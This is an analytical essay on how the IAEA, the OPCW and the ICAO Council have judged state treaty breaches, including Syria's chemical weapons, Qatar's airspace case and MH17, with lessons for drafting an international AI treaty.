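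The delay had some benefits. Inspectors got into many undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, though nobody can say whether a pending referral helped. The delay also won votes. With the same 35 governments on the Board throughout, the majority grew from 19 in November 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September 2026, while the opposition stayed at three.

The delay made the case against Iran less clear. In June 2025 the Board's finding rested on six years of unanswered questions, and Iran could not yet blame a war. By the time the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, much of the argument concerned uranium and buildings that the United States and Israel had bombed, and Iran could describe the whole case as a consequence of the attack. A prompt report would have put the older and stronger charges on the Council's record first.

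A treaty could set a deadline, such as requiring the council to send its finding to the UN Security Council within 30 days. Some governments might then vote against the finding. In June 2025, 11 members abstained even though the Board had postponed the referral, but the resolution would still have passed if 15 of its 19 supporters had also abstained.

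## The chemical weapons organisation and its rulings on Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has separate bodies make findings and decide when to report them, whereas at the IAEA the same 35 governments do both. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. All of them belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Syria is the only member the OPCW has formally found to have broken the ban.

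Whether a chemical is a weapon depends mostly on its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. Waterworks can legally hold chlorine to treat water, but chlorine dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The rule also covers poisons invented after the treaty was written. But a body ruling on a breach may have to judge intent, which the numerical caps in MIRI's drafts avoid.

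### Three organs

The Conference of the States Parties is the principal organ, and only it can suspend a member's rights. It meets every year, and each of the 193 members has one vote. It seeks consensus first. If that fails, the chair waits 24 hours, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

The Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms, under regional quotas that favour countries with large chemical industries. No state has a permanent seat, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election. Substantive decisions need the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA Board's 2011 finding against Syria would have failed under this rule.

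The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and they must tell the Council about any doubt over compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned.

The treaty is less clear about who rules on breaches. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recalls that some negotiators wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and then worked for the Secretariat for 13 years, infers from the voting rules that the Council has the power to judge compliance. After a challenge inspection, the treaty explicitly requires the Council to address whether any non-compliance has occurred.

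For years the OPCW avoided the word "non-compliance". At the end of 1999 almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, often because governments lacked the staff or the laws to prepare them. The Secretariat treated these lapses as deficiencies and sent help, and Trapp reports that national implementation improved over time. Many members of an AI treaty would probably be in the same position, with no regulator able to count the chips in their data centres. Trapp and Tang (2021) point out in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* that the OPCW still issues no regular conclusions on each member's compliance, whereas the IAEA's staff do so every year.

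### Article IX: questions first

A party that suspects another of a breach should, whenever possible, first ask it for clarification. The other state has ten days to send enough information to answer the concern and to explain how that information answers it. The party can also send its question through the Council, which must forward it within 24 hours, and the other state again has ten days to respond.

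If the answer is inadequate, the accuser can ask the Council to try again, and the Director-General may form a group of experts to study the evidence. After that, the accuser can demand a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request, the accuser can seek a special session of the Conference, which requires the support of a third of the members.

In October 2021, 45 countries used the direct route to question Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten-day deadline, but largely with questions for Western governments, and did not provide an explanation.

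### The challenge inspection

A party does not have to go through these exchanges first. It can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The text that the OPCW publishes sets out the timetable to the hour:

1. The accuser sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must specify which provisions it thinks the other state has broken and give the information behind its concern.
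2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. That takes three quarters of all its members, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
4. Within 36 hours of their arrival, the state must take them to the edge of the site, where they can photograph and log departing vehicles and take samples of air and soil. If the two sides disagree about where the site ends, they can negotiate on the spot for up to 72 hours.
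5. The state must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.
6. The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. Besides the facts, it must assess how far the state cooperated.
7. The Council rules on whether there was a breach, and on whether the accuser abused its right.

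To block the inspection, an accused government would have half a day to find 31 members, three quarters of the Council's 41, willing to call the request frivolous, abusive or out of scope. Members that abstain or cannot get instructions from their capitals in time help the inspection go ahead. No great power could rely on winning such a vote. But the accused is excluded only at this stage. When the Council reviews the final report, both sides have a right to take part, and the article does not bar a Council member from voting on its own case.

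The weak point is the delay before inspectors enter a site, which can be five days from the first notice. This matters less with nerve agents, which leave traces in soil and drains, than it would with computer logs, which an operator can erase in minutes. Inspectors are also not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, someone could walk out with a trained model on a drive in their pocket, which is presumably why the MIRI drafts allow searches of people as well as vehicles.

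### Managed access

Chemical companies and defence ministries would never have accepted inspections anywhere, at half a day's notice, without some way to protect their secrets. The convention's answer is managed access, under which the inspectors and the state negotiate what the team may see and do in each part of the site. The state may:

- take sensitive papers out of offices, and cover equipment and displays;
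- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the results do not reveal a commercial recipe;
- let the team choose a certain number or share of the buildings at random, instead of seeing them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the state has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may invoke national security, but not to conceal a breach. If it holds too much back, the inspectors say so in their report, and the Council can draw its own conclusions.

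Most of these measures would work in an AI data centre. Inspectors could count machines under covers, or pick one hall in five at random. Logging off the computers would not work, because the computers are what the inspectors have come to examine. An AI treaty would also need its own version of the restricted chemical test, one that measures how much computing a training run used without exposing the model or the data.

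### Why nobody has asked for one

In nearly three decades, no party has requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as uncharted territory, although investigators had by then confirmed repeated chemical attacks in Syria. Masterson (2021), at the Arms Control Association, was still urging members to set a precedent.

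One reason is that a request is a public accusation. Trapp explains that the treaty leaves governments to weigh the political damage of a formal procedure against quieter methods, and they have usually preferred the quieter ones. The rules also require an accuser to reveal some of what it knows, perhaps including how it found out. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence, and the Council may consider whether the accuser should pay towards the inspection. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Lack of use discourages requests further, since no government wants its own case to be the test of whether the procedure works.

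States also have softer options than the Article IX procedures. After somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain accused Russia but used none of those procedures, according to Trapp and Tang. It asked the Secretariat for technical assistance instead, and OPCW experts came to Britain and confirmed which nerve agent the attacker had used. Such a visit needs only the requesting state's consent, but it does not give inspectors access to the suspected state's laboratories. The OPCW has never ruled that Russia broke the convention.

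Ukraine and Russia have both asked for expert help with their claims of chemical weapons use, but neither has demanded to inspect the other. Ukraine has counted more than 12,500 Russian uses of munitions with hazardous chemicals, and three assistance missions found riot control agents, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples that Ukraine supplied, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 12,5 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). Russia has asked for experts to investigate its claims against Ukraine, according to a report by the Russian state media outlet 俄羅斯衛星通訊社, *莫斯科正在與禁化武組織積極開展合作以調查烏方使用有毒物質的情況* (2026).

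The right to a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, because a government planning a secret factory cannot be sure that no other government will request one. This effect is hard to test and probably fades as years pass without a request. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the problem by requiring a few short-notice inspections of every major party each year. A visit would then not imply an accusation, and the inspectors would get practice.

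### Articles XII and XIV: sanctions and disputes

Article XII gives the Conference the power to impose consequences. If a state fails to correct a problem by the date the Executive Council requested, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights until it complies. If a prohibited activity could seriously damage the purpose of the convention, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, but each government decides whether to adopt them. In particularly serious cases, the Conference must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Executive Council can do so directly if the case is also urgent.

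The article does not set particular penalties for particular breaches. Trapp and Tang explain that the organs must judge the state's willingness to correct the problem and the damage a failure would do. The Conference cannot expel anyone, which is sensible because a state outside the convention would no longer have to admit inspectors.

Under Article XIV, parties that disagree about what the convention means or how it applies must consult and try to settle the matter peacefully. They can take it to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The Council may offer to mediate and may recommend a time limit, but it cannot impose a settlement. The article does not affect Articles IX and XII, so an accused state cannot delay an inspection or a suspension by declaring a legal dispute.

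### Syria joins, and the attacks continue

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Secretariat has verified the destruction of the declared stockpile and, according to the OPCW (2026), of all 27 declared production facilities.

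Reports of new attacks, mostly with chlorine, began early in 2014. No government requested a formal investigation of alleged use, so the Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission that April with Syria's agreement. The mission was to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but it had no mandate to find out who had used them (International Peace Institute, 2017). Over the next years it confirmed many attacks without naming the attackers. A second team looked for gaps in Syria's declaration and found so many that successive Directors-General refused to certify the declaration as complete.

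Syria could accept the mission at first because it could determine what had happened but not who was responsible. A ruling against Syria depended on establishing responsibility, so the mission's findings alone could not support one.

### The joint investigation and the Russian vetoes

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible for attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed. In 2016 the mechanism concluded that Syrian government forces had carried out three chlorine attacks and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas.

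That November the OPCW's Council condemned both, with exactly the 28 votes required. Trapp and Tang treat the Syrian case as the first in which the organisation explicitly declared a member non-compliant. The Security Council then considered sanctions, which Russia and China vetoed in February 2017.

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The joint investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian government in a report dated 26 October. Russia had vetoed a one-year extension of their mandate two days earlier. It vetoed another extension on 16 November and a 30-day stopgap the next day, and the mandate ended.

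Russia's complaints about the investigators' method deserved an answer. The investigators never went to Khan Shaykhun because it was too dangerous, and many of their samples came from people opposed to the government. They visited the air base from which the attack was allegedly launched but took no samples there. A government concerned only with method could have voted to renew the mandate on condition that the work improved. Russia had proposed changes, but it cast the first veto before it could have read the full report.

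Other governments also acted without waiting for inspectors. The United States fired cruise missiles at the Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. In April 2018, American, British and French forces bombed Syrian sites a week after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, and before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the town.

### The decision of June 2018

With the Security Council blocked, Britain and its allies turned to the Conference, where Russia has one vote among 193. On 27 June 2018, a special session voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, passing the required two thirds of votes cast, which was 71. It also allowed the Director-General, when a member asks, to help identify those responsible for an attack on that member's territory.

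Russia argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers. The convention's list of the Secretariat's functions does not include attributing blame. In Russia's view, adding it amounted to amending the treaty, which Article XV allows only if no party votes against. Russia also said that only the Security Council may assign responsibility for acts that threaten international peace. Its support for the joint mechanism in 2015 was consistent with this, because the Security Council had created that body.

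Supporters of the decision based their reply on the same text. Under Article VIII, the Conference may decide any matter within the scope of the convention, including the powers of the Secretariat, and must act to promote the convention's purpose. The Secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The rules for investigating alleged use also require inspectors to report anything that might help identify the origin of a weapon. Before the dispute began, the International Peace Institute had described an Article IX investigation as one into whether a state party had used a chemical weapon. The decision also gave the Secretariat no power to punish anyone, so it took no power away from the Security Council.

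The reply is stronger, because a power to delegate functions would mean little if it covered only those the treaty already lists. Russia's best point is narrower. The duty to report on a weapon's origin belongs to a procedure that has rules for notice and sampling and that a member must start by formal request, and nobody had made such a request about Syria. The Conference let a mission with looser rules make the same kind of finding.

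No court has settled the question. The Conference or the Council could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion with the General Assembly's authorisation, but neither has done so. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a group of experts to examine the decision, but the Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30. The Conference therefore decided the extent of its own powers, as international organisations usually do. In 1962, when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping, the ICJ advised that each UN organ must, at least at first, determine its own jurisdiction. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this kind of dispute by stating that inspectors may name the state responsible.

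### How the Investigation and Identification Team worked

The Secretariat's new unit, the Investigation and Identification Team, began work in June 2019. It investigated attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed and the joint mechanism had not resolved. For each attack, it set out possible explanations, including that opponents of the government had staged it, and tested them against the evidence. It interviewed witnesses, commissioned new laboratory work and studied bomb fragments, videos, satellite images, medical records and flight observations. Syria refused to cooperate, so the team could not visit the sites.

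Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found that Syrian air force jets from Shayrat air base had dropped sarin bombs on the 24th and the 30th, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on the hospital on the 25th. The attacks injured or killed over 100 people. Impurities in the sarin matched Syria's production method, which used an ingredient from its declared stockpile. The team also concluded from the chain of command that such attacks would have needed orders from senior officers.

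Later reports found the Syrian air force responsible for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma that April. A fourth report, in 2024, attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to the Islamic State. The team therefore also blamed an enemy of the Syrian government, which is evidence against the charge that it had decided the answer in advance.

Douma was the most disputed case. In 2019 leaked papers showed that an OPCW engineer thought the gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The Director-General answered that this engineer and another dissenting inspector had not seen all the evidence. In its 2023 report, the team examined the staging theory at length and rejected it. This was a better answer than the Director-General's because outsiders could check the reasoning. Inspectors will sometimes disagree, and a treaty could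 let dissenters record their views, as judges do, so that they don't have to leak them.

The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe that something had happened, which UN commissions of inquiry also use. This is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires, and lawyers usually place it below the balance of probabilities, the standard Carlson recommends for the IAEA. It is defensible for a finding that leads to more questions or a loss of voting rights, but would be a poor basis for bombing a data centre under a clause like MIRI's Article XII.

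In its first report, the team stated that it was "not a judicial or quasi-judicial body" with authority to assign individual criminal responsibility, and that final findings of non-compliance were up to the Council and the Conference. This was legally correct, but in practice the team left them little to decide. The convention forbids the use of chemical weapons under any circumstances, so the team's finding that a Syrian jet had dropped sarin meant that Syria had breached it. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* called the report the Secretariat's first formal charge that a member had broken this rule.

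Under a numerical cap on AI training, a factual finding would likewise come close to being a ruling. If a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspector who reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has in effect reported a violation. The accused party therefore needs a chance to respond before the inspectors publish, because by the time the council votes it may be too late to change anyone's mind.

### The ruling and the suspension

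On 9 July 2020 the Council responded to the Ltamenah report by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria did none of this. Abdulghany heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war.

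The Oman Observer reported that France then introduced a motion on behalf of 46 countries. On 21 April 2021, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold any office. It could still attend and submit documents, and it kept all its obligations. Russia, China and Iran were among the 15 states that voted against the motion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

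| Date | Body | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | OPCW Council | Condemn Syria and the Islamic State | 28–4–9 |
| February 2017 | UN Security Council | Sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria | 9–3–3, vetoed |
| 24 October 2017 | UN Security Council | Extend the joint investigation by a year | 11–2–2, vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | UN Security Council | Extend it by a year | 11–2–2, vetoed |
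| 17 November 2017 | UN Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12–2–1, vetoed |
| June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the Secretariat identify perpetrators | 82–24, abstentions not counted |
| July 2020 | OPCW Council | Give Syria 90 days to comply | 29–3–9 |
| April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87–15–34 |
| July 2026 | OPCW Council | Restore them | Consensus |

The Security Council drafts all received at least nine votes but were vetoed. The OPCW could rule because no member has a veto there, but the two-thirds rule made its Council's votes close. The OPCW Council's 2016 decision would have failed with one vote fewer, and its 2020 decision with two fewer. The suspension passed easily in the Conference, where abstentions do not count.

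The penalty was mild. Syria lost a vote it had seldom been able to use to much effect, and no evidence suggests that the penalty changed the conduct of Bashar al-Assad's government. The suspension came over four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, and the Secretariat still could not enter the places where it suspected that Syria was hiding weapons. In October 2025 the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government, in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

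### Syria's return

Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government remained bound by Syria's treaty obligations, because a change of government does not release a state from them. It soon accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the Investigation and Identification Team's. From March 2025 inspectors took samples, interviewed former weapons scientists and collected documents. Syria had declared 26 sites in 2013. The Secretariat now had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

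In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to add facilities, munitions and storage sites. This confirmed the Secretariat's years of reports that Assad's declaration was false. The hidden weapons support the findings on the attacks less directly, because they show that the air force could have carried out the attacks but do not prove who dropped a particular bomb.

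Restoring Syria's rights was legally awkward because, under the 2021 decision, the suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every step the Council had demanded. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still open on 29 June 2026. Under those terms, a government that had opened its sites would have remained under a penalty for its predecessor's secrecy, possibly for years.

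The Conference had already provided a way around this in November 2025, when it authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made" and added that the decision created no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). On 9 July 2026 the Council restored them by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. Syria had been the first member to receive this penalty, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

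The OPCW handled this better than the IAEA, which never formally closed its case against Iraq. But the original condition was badly drafted. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect governments to change during a long suspension. They could let a council restore rights in stages, for example by returning the vote once inspectors have full access and the right to hold office once the accounts are complete.

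In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, and in early November a team found equipment that had probably been used to make or use such weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. At the Conference later that month, Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and end the exceptional measures against the country, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy*. The minister who led its delegation, Raed al-Saleh, had previously run the White Helmets, the rescue workers whose samples and testimony Russia and Assad's government had dismissed for years.

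## The aviation council that hears cases between states

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, decides cases that one state brings against another. The IAEA and OPCW councils, by contrast, mostly rule on what their own inspectors report. The losing state can appeal the ICAO Council's decision to the ICJ. As Foysal (2025) notes in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, no other treaty in force gives the ICJ such a role.

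Deciding disputes is a small part of the Council's work, most of which is technical and administrative. The Assembly of all 193 member states elects the Council's member governments for three-year terms. The Council had 36 members when it decided the cases described here. An amendment that took effect on 12 June 2026 raised the number to 40, and on 20 November the Assembly elected Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia to the new seats, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. No state has a veto or a permanent seat. Russia failed to win re-election in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and failed again in 2025, as the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications reported in *Russia blocked from ICAO Council*.

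### Articles 84 to 88 of the Chicago Convention

The Chicago Convention of 1944 founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Article 84, if members disagree about what the convention means or how it applies and cannot settle the dispute by negotiation, any state concerned can take it to the ICAO Council, which must decide it. The accused state does not have to agree, because it accepted the procedure when it joined. Leloudas, in *The ICAO Council and Settlement of Differences between States*, calls this a mandatory power. The United States, China and Russia do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but all three have accepted that aviation disputes can reach it by this route.

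The procedure in ICAO's *Rules for the Settlement of Differences* (1975) resembles a court's. The applicant files a written case with its evidence and a statement that negotiations failed. The accused state replies in writing or first objects that the Council has no jurisdiction, and the Council must decide any such objection before going further. The Council may hear the case itself or give it to a five-member committee. It can commission an outside enquiry, and can invite the parties to negotiate at any time before it rules. Its written decision must include its reasons and the vote count.

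Unlike a member of the IAEA Board, a Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party. But this rule can cause a deadlock, because the convention also requires a majority of the Council's members to approve a decision. In the Qatar dispute, three of the 36 members were parties. According to the judgment in ICJ (2020), Qatar's opponents complained to the court that the Council had required 19 votes, a majority of all 36 members, when 17 votes, a majority of the 33 eligible members, should have been enough. The judges did not say which count was right.

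Council members cannot vote on a dispute to which they are parties, but a decision still needs 19 votes, a majority of all 36 members. This could matter a great deal in a dispute with many parties. Russia has brought a case against 37 states over the airspace bans and aviation sanctions they imposed after its invasion of Ukraine. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that the case may test the Council's ability to approve any decision. If 18 members were parties, the other 18 could not reach 19 votes even if they all agreed. An AI treaty that barred parties from voting should therefore count the majority only among the members that may vote.

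The losing state has 60 days after receiving the decision to appeal to the ICJ or, if the parties agree, to an arbitral tribunal. If a state in the dispute has not accepted the Court's Statute, each side names an arbitrator under Article 85. The president of the Council chooses one for a side that has not done so within three months.

Under Article 86, an appeal suspends the Council's decision unless the decision is about whether an airline is complying with the convention. Those rulings stay in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. An AI treaty could similarly suspend orders to pay compensation during an appeal but keep orders to stop a training run in force. A stop order would be useless if the developer could finish the run while its government appealed.

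The convention backs final decisions with two sanctions. Article 87 obliges every member to close its airspace to an airline that the Council finds is defying such a decision. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend a defaulting state's voting power in both the Assembly and the Council. There has not yet been a final decision to enforce, because the Council first decided a case on its merits in 2025 and Russia's appeal suspended that decision.

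Article 87 is the stronger of the two because each government enforces it at its own borders without waiting for the Security Council, and an airline that cannot fly abroad loses money at once. The equivalent in an AI treaty would require every party to bar a developer that defies a ruling from its cloud services and market. That would hurt a company with foreign customers but have little effect on a military laboratory.

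### Qatar's airspace case

On 5 June 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airports and airspace to Qatari aircraft. They accused Qatar of breaking agreements it had signed in Riyadh in 2013 and 2014, and of failing in its duties to fight terrorism and stay out of their internal affairs.

Qatar first asked for help under the Council's general power to consider any matter a member raises. At an extraordinary session on 31 July, the Council avoided the question of whether the bans were legal and worked on contingency routes over the high seas. On 30 October, Qatar applied for a ruling under Article 84 and filed a parallel case under a separate agreement on transit flights.

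The four states objected that the real dispute was about Qatar's conduct outside aviation. In their view, the bans were lawful countermeasures, and an aviation body could not judge that defence without ruling on terrorism and interference. They also objected that Qatar had never tried to negotiate. On 29 June 2018 the Council rejected both objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. It voted by secret ballot, without deliberating first, and gave no reasons.

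The four states appealed, and on 14 July 2020 the ICJ unanimously rejected their appeal. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), the Council had jurisdiction because Qatar's claim required it to interpret the Chicago Convention. The dispute was part of a wider quarrel, as legal disputes between states often are, but that did not remove the Council's jurisdiction, and neither did calling the bans countermeasures. The judges relied on the court's 1972 ruling in a similar case between India and Pakistan, which held that if a defence could remove a tribunal's jurisdiction, a state could escape the tribunal by choosing a suitable defence.

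Under an AI treaty, a government caught exceeding a training limit might well answer that a rival had broken the treaty first or had attacked its networks. By the ICJ's reasoning, the treaty's council could examine that claim as far as necessary to decide the case.

The judges required a genuine attempt to negotiate that had reached deadlock, but accepted that a state can make the attempt inside an international organisation. They found that Qatar's letters to ICAO in June and July 2017 were enough, especially as senior officials of the four states had said they would not negotiate.

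### What the judges said about a political organ

The four states also argued that it would offend "judicial propriety" for the Council to decide only part of the dispute, or to decide matters that its members had never consented to put before it. The judges answered that this concept hardly fits the Council, because its members represent governments rather than sitting as independent individuals, and settling disputes does not make it a judicial institution "in the proper sense of that term". They also saw no harm to the integrity of the Council's work if it considered matters outside aviation solely to decide an aviation dispute.

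Besides the lack of reasons and deliberation, the four states objected to the secret ballot and to getting only as much speaking time between them as Qatar had alone. The judges replied briefly that jurisdiction was an objective question of law, that the Council had answered it correctly, and that the procedure had not prejudiced "in any fundamental way the requirements of a just procedure". They added that they could review future decisions better if the Council gave its reasons.

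The Court therefore never really decided whether a political organ can judge fairly. It could avoid the question because it could work out for itself whether the Council had jurisdiction, however badly the Council had reached its own decision. This works less well for factual disputes. If a council finds that a data centre ran a forbidden training job, an appeal court cannot confirm that by reading the treaty. It has to rely on the council's handling of the evidence or examine the evidence again.

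Two judges had doubts. Kirill Gevorgian, the Court's Russian member, pointed out that Council delegates act on instructions from their governments, and thought the Court was wrong to apply principles about its own jurisdiction to the Council. Berman (2020), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Berman*, agreed that the appeal should fail but doubted that Article 84 gives the Council judicial power at all. He preferred to see it as an expert administrative body that gives authoritative rulings on what the convention requires of everyone. He also thought his colleagues had been too relaxed about procedure and should have told the Council plainly that a decision without reasons was unacceptable.

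Berman's reading would suit many questions under an AI treaty, such as whether a new training method counts towards a computing cap. It is less convincing when a particular state is accused of breaking a rule, because such a case needs findings about what that state did.

Qatar never received a ruling on the flight bans. The argument over jurisdiction alone took more than two and a half years, and the Gulf states ended the boycott by political agreement in January 2021.

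### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk anti-aircraft missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting government forces. All 298 people on board died. A joint investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the missile system to a Russian army brigade. In July 2015 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have created an international criminal tribunal for the case.

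The Netherlands and Australia opened talks with Russia about its responsibility, but Russia withdrew in October 2020. In March 2022 the two governments brought a case to the ICAO Council under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members added that article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

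The Council rejected Russia's objections to its jurisdiction in 2023. On 17 June 2024 Russia's representative wrote that the country intended to stop taking part, according to a Council record published by ICAO. The Council continued without Russia, as the ICJ had done when the United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case. On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claims well founded in fact and in law. ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. UK Government's *MH17* reports "a clear majority" for the decision but gives no vote count.

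The written decision followed on 30 June, and this time it gave reasons. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) explains that the two governments wanted compensation and an order that Russia negotiate with them. The Council required Russia to hold talks on reparations, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, which reports Russia's objections to the ruling. This is a mild remedy for 298 deaths, and Russia had already walked out of such talks once.

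Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026. In early November, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia was challenging the decision on nine legal, procedural and factual grounds. She also said that the appeal had put the decision on hold and that the case had reached the merits stage. If the judges uphold the decision and Russia still refuses to negotiate, the Assembly could suspend Russia's vote. Russia has no Council seat, so it would lose only its vote in the Assembly, whose next regular session is in 2028.

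Russia has argued, among other things, that the convention does not apply in an armed conflict (The Moscow Times, 2025). Article 89 does preserve states' freedom of action "in case of war", whether they are belligerents or neutrals. But in 2014 Russia denied that it was fighting in Ukraine, so it would have to claim a belligerent's freedom in a war it said it was not in. The argument would also remove much of the value of Article 3 bis, since armed forces rarely fire at airliners in places entirely at peace.

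Russia has a better case on how the Council established the facts. The Council has no investigators of its own, and relied on the joint investigation and a report by the Dutch Safety Board. The Netherlands was therefore both the accuser and a main source of the evidence. Russia had no part in the joint investigation, and says the missile was Ukrainian. The Council's rules would have allowed it to commission an independent enquiry, which Russia says it proposed.

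There are good reasons to think the Council was right anyway. In November 2022, after a long public trial, a Dutch court convicted three men over the attack and acquitted a fourth for lack of evidence. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges are independent, also held Russia responsible. Both courts relied heavily on the joint investigation, so the three findings are not separate proofs, but judges tested that evidence twice and accepted it. A council for an AI treaty might not have such an investigation to rely on, so it should have inspectors who work for neither side.

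### Votes on instructions

In July 2026 Zakharova made the same complaint for the Russian government that Gevorgian had made in 2020, that Council members are not independent judges or arbitrators but representatives of states. This is true, and the Council's record gives some reason to worry about it. In March 1984 it condemned the Soviet Union's use of force against the Korean airliner. Five years later it only deplored the loss of an Iranian airliner that an American warship had shot down, killing 290 people, and attributed the disaster to errors in identifying the aircraft. Neither decision was an Article 84 ruling, and the circumstances differed, but the Council's friendlier attitude to the United States probably contributed to the gentler wording.

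The secret ballot gives delegates some protection, because an ally cannot easily check how they voted. It also makes it harder for the Council to give reasons. Qatar told the ICJ that the absence of open deliberation and reasons was a natural consequence of secret voting. The Council did give reasons in the MH17 case, seven weeks after the vote. Russia therefore has specific reasons to challenge, and the ICJ can review them. But the published reasons can't prove that delegates voted on that basis rather than on orders from their capitals.

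ICAO has tried to improve the procedure without settling what kind of body the Council is. According to ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 2*, a working group met eight times to revise the 1957 rules, and it tried to avoid the theoretical question of whether the Council's role was judicial or quasi-judicial, concentrating on making cases faster and more transparent. A new edition is dated 2024, but the changes apply only to later cases, so they did not govern the MH17 decision.

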